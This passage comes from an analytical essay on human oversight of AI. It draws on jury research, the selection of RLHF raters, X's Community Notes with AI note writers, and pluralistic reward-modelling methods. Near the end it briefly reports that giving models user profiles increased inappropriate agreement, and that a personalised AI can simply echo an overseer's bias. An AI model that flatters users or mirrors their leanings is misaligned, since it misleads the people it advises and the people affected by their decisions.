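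Death qualification may also make juries less careful. On juries that included two to four people who would never impose death, members answered an average of 9.2 of 14 questions about the evidence correctly, compared with 8.5 on the other juries. The difference remained among members who would have passed the screening.

### The Supreme Court's answer

An Arkansas jury convicted Ardia McCree of murder after the judge removed eight prospective jurors who opposed the death penalty. McCree argued that this research made his conviction unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). The majority first criticised the evidence. Only six of the 15 studies measured the effect on verdicts, and the Court had already found three of those too weak in 1968. The other three used people who were not sworn jurors in a real case. Only Cowan and colleagues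 had excluded people who could not judge guilt fairly, and nobody could say how often the removed jurors would have changed a verdict.

In his dissent in *Lockhart v. McCree*, Justice Marshall replied that the research was strong because researchers had reached the same result with different people and methods. He also pointed out that courts themselves had often prevented studies of real juries.

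The majority then assumed that death qualification does make juries somewhat more likely to convict, and upheld it anyway. In its view, a jury is impartial if it is made up of "jurors who will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts", whatever their mix of views. The same 12 people could have ended up on McCree's jury by chance, it reasoned, and nobody would have objected. If the Constitution required a balance of views, judges would have to count Democrats and Republicans, young and old, on every jury.

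The argument from chance is weak, because a rule that makes one result more likely in every trial is different from luck, which can favour either side. A weighted coin is unfair even if a fair coin could have produced the same run of heads. The practical objection is stronger, because there is no obvious limit to how many attitudes a court might have to balance. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* describes death qualification as the legal system's longstanding answer to public disagreement about execution.

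The European Union's AI Act similarly sets requirements for each overseer's competence, but not for the mix of people in a team.

### Raters chosen for agreement

OpenAI, for example, deliberately screened for a disposition when it chose raters for InstructGPT in 2022. Besides the 75% cut-off for agreement, according to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers tested applicants on flagging sensitive text, compared applicants' rankings of outputs with their own, and graded answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

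An agreement test measures care and taste together. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 items have a clear answer and 40 depend on taste. A careful applicant who dislikes what the researchers like might match them on 57 of the clear items and 12 of the taste items, scoring 69 and failing. A careless applicant who shares their taste might match them on 45 clear items and 32 taste items, scoring 77 and passing. The company could separate the two qualities by scoring the clear items on their own.

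In 2022, Anthropic chose raters for the quality of their conversations. People who write sophisticated messages may also share tastes, so this method can still select for disposition. DeepMind's researchers instead asked raters whether an answer broke a specific rule, such as a ban on financial advice. This leaves less room for raters' tastes but gives more influence to whoever writes the rules. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all, so outsiders can't easily tell which dispositions a developer has selected.

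### Choosing people by their record

An employer could ignore traits and keep the people whose past decisions turned out best, but those records partly reflect luck. Suppose overseers are right 80% of the time on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over n cases, luck adds a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 5.7 points when n is 50. After 50 cases, most of the differences in their records would be luck. The table shows what happens if the employer picks the 10% of overseers with the best records.

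| Cases with a known outcome | How much better than average they look | How much better they really are |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 4.9 points |

With 50 cases each, the chosen overseers appear to be right 91% of the time, but their future accuracy would be about 82%. Fifty usable cases may take a long time to collect. If the outcome becomes known in only one in ten cases, an overseer has to make 500 decisions to get them. The decisions also affect which outcomes become known, and some overseers may have easier caseloads than others. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm were fairly consistent, but judges in that study had about 600 cases each on average.

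Severity is easier to measure than accuracy because every decision is evidence of it, even when the outcome is unknown. If true approval rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, an overseer's approval rate over 50 randomly assigned cases would correlate about 0.58 with their true rate. That is nearly three times the questionnaire's correlation with severity, so even a short record would predict severity better.

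Raters' judgments often can't be checked against an outcome. A company can compare their answers with its own, which again rewards agreement, or with other raters' answers, which rewards conformity. It could also repeat some items to see which raters contradict themselves. It would have to test each rater this way, because none of the traits measured in PluriHarms predicted inconsistency.

### Guidance and training

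Instead of changing the people, an organisation could tell them when to override. In the detention example, a rule that set the threshold at 30% would give the severe overseer (21%) and the lenient one (41%) the same threshold, if both understood and followed it. Whoever wrote the rule would then decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Requiring overseers to give reasons may do little by itself. In Kentucky, for example, judges could override a recommendation by writing "flight risk".

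People may not understand the guidance they are given. Cowan and colleagues' jurors heard half an hour of legal instructions and then correctly answered an average of 11.8 of 18 true-or-false questions about them, when guessing would have given 9. One jury decided that second-degree murder meant a premeditated killing without extreme hatred. Discussion often failed to correct such mistakes. The jurors couldn't take notes while they watched, so an overseer with a short written rule on the screen should do better, but an employer would need to test this.

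Warnings about bias have had mixed results. Holland & Hart's *Can You Reliably Ask Jurors Not to Be Biased* describes a 2025 experiment by Lawrence and colleagues, in which instructions on unconscious bias led mock jurors to favour Black plaintiffs more often. The jurors may have become less prejudiced, or may have favoured these plaintiffs to compensate for bias.

Being questioned might itself prepare people to judge. Zeisel and Diamond formed extra juries from people the court had not questioned individually, and 80% of these jurors voted guilty on the first ballot, compared with 64% of the real and dismissed jurors, who had all answered questions. Zeisel and Diamond suggest that questioning may make people take the task more seriously, or that people convict more readily when nobody's freedom depends on the verdict. The second explanation fits less well, because the dismissed jurors' votes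 didn't count either, and only 66% of them voted guilty.

There is little good evidence on training people to oversee AI. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to tell whether training was the reason.

### Showing the judge both sides

An organisation could also let overseers hear two sides, as jurors do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether hearing a second side helps people whose beliefs might mislead them. From a pool of 650, they chose 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds of questioning AI advisers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, one copy argued a randomly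 chosen side, so it was right about half the time.

| Participants | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream participants and sceptics. The researchers report that debate helped mainstream participants most, because this group ended 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a single adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. But the mainstream gap was larger because the single adviser made those participants less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and in 8.6% of debates.

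The experiment is a weaker test of disposition than it seems. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others, so their beliefs can't have misled them much more on these claims. Debate left the small gap unchanged.

The single adviser was also unusually bad. Based on the published figures, participants ended up right about 84% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and about 37% when it argued for a wrong one. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would have helped them as much as the debates did, and a more accurate one would have helped them more. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how much to trust the AI.

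*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on unfamiliar science and technology, with 507 people across five experiments. Each person judged only one dispute, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. However, people who gave up a mistaken belief and guessed would be right half the time, which could account for about half of the gain. The percentages imply that only 92 people took part in the main debate test, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The improvement on a related question asked after the debate was not statistically significant.

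Both experiments used claims that are either true or false. In the threshold model, a debate can correct an overseer's estimate of p. But it can't establish a correct answer to how bad a wrongful detention is compared with a missed crime, so a severe overseer with accurate beliefs might hear both sides and remain just as severe.

### Who may be left out

Coyne argues that a developer's reasons for excluding a rater depend on what the ratings are for. When raters judge a question of fact, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine, their ratings are evidence, and the developer may exclude people who lack the relevant knowledge. Whether a phrase is offensive, however, depends on what a community thinks, so the developer needs a fair sample of that community, and removing people with unusual views would distort it.

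Coyne treats political controversy differently. Coyne thinks raters should have authority, as representatives of the public, over whether a model should take a position on a disputed election or refuse to answer. A developer that removed the most severe raters because of their severity would undermine that authority, even if the remaining raters agreed with one another more. For matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, Coyne thinks developers may largely follow their own taste and choose raters who share it.

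The same person could therefore be a poor choice for one task and still be entitled to take part in another. Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality, with its own rules for selecting people. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. But it would make it harder for a company to screen raters for agreement, present the results as the public's choice, and so shift responsibility for its own preferences onto the raters.

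One objection is that raters can't have real authority over a company that hires them, writes their questions and decides how to combine their answers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and accept their decisions. But such agencies usually have legal protection, while a company can stop hiring a contractor whose ratings it dislikes. Raters would need similar protection to have much authority.

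Even a group with authority may need to exclude someone who won't do the task. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to jurors who refuse to consider a death sentence. But it also let courts remove them from the decision on guilt, partly because Arkansas wanted to avoid presenting the same evidence to two juries. AI developers have much less need to exclude people so broadly. If a rater refuses to judge violent material, the developer can give that material to someone else and keep the rater for everything else.

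## Combining several people's judgements

An organisation that keeps people with different dispositions needs a rule for turning their judgements into one decision. The simplest is to average them. When n overseers estimate the same defendant's risk,

variance of the average = shared variance + individual variance / n.

Individual variance comes from differences between overseers, such as one person's severity or another's bad morning, while shared variance comes from leanings the whole group has, perhaps because the same court hired and trained them all.

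If individual leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points and shared leanings have a standard deviation of 5, a single overseer's estimate is typically off by 11.2 points. The average of four overseers' estimates is typically off by 7.1 points, and the average of 25 by 5.4. Adding more overseers cannot bring the typical error below 5 points.

### What a majority vote does to a common leaning

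Averaging leaves a common leaning the same size, but voting can enlarge it. If each of 11 independent overseers has a 60% chance of approving a harsh recommendation, the chance that at least six approve is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11,

which is about 75%.

| Chance that one overseer approves | Majority of 3 approves | Majority of 11 approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
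| 15% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |

The 60% approval rate might mean that each overseer approves 60% of the time in such cases. It might also mean that 60% of a court's overseers always approve in such cases and the rest never do. If the court then picks overseers at random, two identical defendants would get different decisions 48% of the time from single overseers and 37% of the time from panels of 11. Panels are somewhat more consistent because they side with the larger group of overseers more often than a single overseer does.

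The same arithmetic underlies the best-known argument for group decisions, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. His jury theorem applies when an odd number of people vote independently on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 25% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

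Overseers with a common disposition don't meet these conditions. If each is right 70% of the time in four fifths of cases, but only 20% of the time in the rest, where a shared prejudice misleads them, then each is right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example. But even an enormous panel of them would be right only 80% of the time, because it would get nearly every case in the last fifth wrong. A related problem, raised by Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, is that modern extensions of the theorem assume people weigh evidence perfectly. The theorem also needs a right answer, which a dispute about values may not have.

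### When groups are more biased than their members

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, looked for studies that compared the biases of individuals and groups. They found fewer than 30, which covered 15 kinds of bias and showed no consistent pattern. Groups were sometimes more biased than individuals, sometimes less and sometimes about the same.

They argue that much of the inconsistency comes from how groups reach decisions and how close the case is. If a bias raises each person's chance of voting to convict from 45% to 55%, the table shows that a majority vote among 11 people widens that 10-point gap to about 27 points. If the evidence is weak and the same 10-point bias raises the chance from 5% to 15%, the gap almost disappears.

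Studies of mock juries broadly fit this account. In one by MacCoun, a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and 18 points among four-person juries. The main exception is an experiment by Kaplan and Miller, in which a lawyer's obnoxious behaviour affected jurors' views of the defendant's guilt before they deliberated but not afterwards. Kaplan argued that discussion corrects the bias because it concentrates on the evidence. Kerr and colleagues reply that the evidence in these cases was very strong or very weak, so a majority process would have shrunk the bias whatever the jurors talked about.

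Groups don't always follow the majority. If a group is equally likely to adopt any view that at least one member holds, its decisions move towards an even split between the views, which usually weakens a leaning that members share. A strong norm can also favour one side. Evenly split criminal juries are about four times as likely to acquit as to convict, which Kerr and colleagues attribute to the legal rules that protect defendants.

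Their analysis leaves out personality traits, because a difference between strict and lenient people doesn't show which of them is biased. The voting arithmetic still applies to traits. It is consistent with the finding that jurors' attitudes explain less of their verdicts after deliberation than before, because that finding is about differences between jurors. Discussion brings the members of a mixed jury closer together, so their individual attitudes matter less, but a leaning that most of them share can still have more influence on the verdict.

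### The severity shift

Discussion can make a group harsher than its typical member. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied punitive damages, which a jury can add to an award to punish a wrongdoer. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service sat on over 500 six-person mock juries and recorded their own judgements before deliberating.

Juries that decided in dollars usually awarded more than their median member had proposed. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen alone. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this severity shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic.

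When juries instead rated the severity of punishment on a fixed scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A majority process would produce roughly this pattern, but it can't explain the dollar results, because a group that settled on its middle view would not have shifted its award. Dollar awards have no natural upper limit, so the shift is probably a greater danger for overseers who set fines or compensation than for those who only approve or reject.

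### How to set up a panel of overseers

These results suggest that overseers should record their judgements independently before any discussion. They should also do so before seeing the AI's advice, because the advice is another influence they all share. If every member of a panel gives the advice a weight of w, and the AI has a lean of b, then

lean of the panel's average = w × b + (1 − w) × (shared human lean + average personal lean).

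Adding members shrinks only the last term. With w at 0.65, an AI that overstates risk by 10 points adds 6.5 points to the panel's estimate, whether the panel has one member or a hundred. If members commit to their own estimates before seeing the AI's, the court can then choose how much weight to give the AI's estimate.

When overseers independently propose amounts, the median is safer than the mean. If five overseers propose fines of $1,000, $2,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $50,000, the mean is $11,600 and the median is $2,000. But using the median discards the fifth overseer's alarm, even if that person noticed something the others missed. A court could require the panel to discuss such outliers and then vote again in private.

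A mixed panel helps only if its decision rule lets the minority affect the result. In the detention example, the severe overseer approved detention above a 21% risk and the lenient one above 41%. A panel of three severe and two lenient overseers voting by majority would detain everyone above 21%, as five severe ones would. Replacing one severe member with someone whose threshold is 30% would raise the panel's threshold to 30%, because the member with the middle threshold decides the vote. The lenient members could also persuade others during discussion, as Left Party lay judges in Sweden seem to have done.

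A court can change the result more directly by changing how many approvals it requires. If each of three overseers independently has a 60% chance of approving detention, the defendant is detained 94% of the time when one approval is enough, 65% when a majority is needed and 22% when all three must agree. Requiring agreement therefore works like a stricter threshold. The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they would let through 1%. But if 8% of false matches involve lookalikes who would fool anyone, two checkers would still let through about 8%.

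### Counting agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a rule designed to stop the larger political camp from deciding everything. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the system predicts each rating with the equation

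predicted rating = mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The software works in three steps:

1. It collects everyone's ratings of many notes.
2. It searches for the values of leniency, quality and viewpoint that best reproduce those ratings. It doesn't ask anyone about politics, but infers viewpoints from which raters tend to agree.
3. It shows a note publicly if the note's quality is above a set level.

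In a simple case, the mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and 80% of them have a viewpoint of +1 while the rest have −1. Note A averages 0.9 in the larger camp and 0.1 in the smaller, while Note B averages 0.7 in both. A has the higher overall average, 0.74 against 0.70. But the equation accounts for A's ratings with a viewpoint of +0.4 and a quality of 0, and for B's with a viewpoint of 0 and a quality of 0.2, so B is closer to publication.

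This rule's leniency term removes a rater's general severity, much as the examiners' model does, and its viewpoint term discounts support that comes from only one side. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the inferred viewpoint closely follows political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. The rule would still treat a dislike shared by both sides as a sign of low quality, so it can't remove a leaning that everyone has.

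### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the daily number of notes rated helpful had risen by 86% a year later. Their own AI, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of helpful notes in June 2026, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people.

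People still decide which notes appear, but their tastes now also shape what the AI writes. Miller and colleagues trained one of the AI's models on data about what raters had found helpful. Another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. It takes the raters' viewpoints into account, but the early raters can still prevent everyone else from judging the note.

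Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI's notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI was at a disadvantage because X showed it a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The software pulls quality scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so a late note can fail even if the people who see it like it.

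On a scale from 0 to 1, individual ratings of the AI's notes were about 0.10 higher than those of human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had an average quality score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes.

The rule's main drawbacks are that it delays notes and keeps some from being published. A note needs about ten ratings before it can be published, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Even in the broadest list of posts available to AI writers, the median post was about three hours old. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes reached helpful status.

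Only 1.8% of "collaborative notes" did so. An AI drafts these notes and then revises them in response to raters' suggestions. Revision improved the notes, but the median note had only five raters, even counting all its versions together. Those raters were also more politically polarised than raters of other notes, and suggestions from the most partisan of them were associated with smaller improvements. But 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes.

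A court or bank would find it hard to copy this rule. X doesn't show a note when its raters disagree. But a person in jail needs an answer within hours, so a court would have to decide in advance whether disagreement means release or detention. That default would settle many of the cases in which overseers' dispositions matter most.

### Training on more than one set of preferences

Developers face a similar choice when they combine ratings for training. Keeping every rating worked best for Ali and colleagues, but the usual reward model still merges the ratings into a single score. Several newer methods keep more of the disagreement, and each lets a different group decide the result.

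Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed an early alternative, Jury Learning, in 2022. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. A model predicts how individual raters with those characteristics would judge each item, and the system combines the predictions. When the researchers asked practitioners to choose juries for moderating online comments, their choices changed 14% of the results. The jury's dispositions prevail, so whoever selects the jury has great influence. The method makes this choice visible, but it relies on predicting the judgements of people who never saw the item, and Orlikowski and colleagues found demographics a poor basis for such predictions.

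*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can represent sufficiently diverse preferences. It uses a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's expected score. *MPO* (2025) explains that this gives priority to whichever reward is doing worst. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one, and the method gives up some average benefit to protect the smaller group.

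Which group counts as worst off can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. In the college-advice example, the 80% of users who are well-off value information about the Pell Grant at −1, and the other 20% value it at +10. If leaving the information out counts as zero for everyone, the 80% are the worst-off group whenever it appears, so the model should never show it. If the developer instead measures each group's loss relative to its favourite answer, the losses are equal when the model shows the information 91% of the time. Both results ignore the penalty for departing from the original model. Choices between outputs reveal only differences in value, so the developer can't use them to determine the zero point.

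Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method predicts a range of scores for each output instead of one. A developer can then see which outputs divide people and avoid those that many would dislike. In their example with numbered outputs, half of the raters valued the output numbered 0.9 at 1.8, and half valued it at 0. A developer who trained a model to satisfy the least happy tenth of raters would prefer the output numbered 0.7, which everyone valued at 0.7. The most dissatisfied raters would then determine the choice, and others would lose answers they would love. The range also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

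*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. In the shoplifting example, no single set of scores could match all three comparisons, but two reward models can match them exactly. One, with a weight of 60%, ranks the replies lenient, firm, harsh, and the other, with 40%, ranks them firm, harsh, lenient. The method doesn't need labels showing which group each rater belongs to. The paper proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error allowed, so halving the error takes about twice as many models.

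Each reward model produces its own version of the language model. If the developer picks a version at random for each user, each view appears in proportion to its support, and a 55% majority no longer determines 88% of answers. But two users with the same question may get opposite advice. The paper also proves that leaving out extreme models barely affects the match. This is convenient for a developer, but it means that a small group with unusual views could disappear from the system almost unnoticed.

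Personalised reward models follow each user's disposition. Li, Lipton and Leqi's version learns a profile of each user while training the language model, so the model can give blunt answers to one person and gentle ones to another. This approach needs feedback from each user and gives up a common standard. It may also encourage flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that showing models a user's profile increased inappropriate agreement.

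Personalisation is a poor fit for overseers because their decisions affect other people. If a bail judge's disposition adds d to every risk estimate, giving weight w to an AI with no lean reduces this to (1 − w)d. An AI that has learned to estimate risk as the judge does also adds d, so the final lean is (1 − w)d + wd = d. The judge would get advice that seemed to confirm each decision, and defendants would face the same severity as without the AI.
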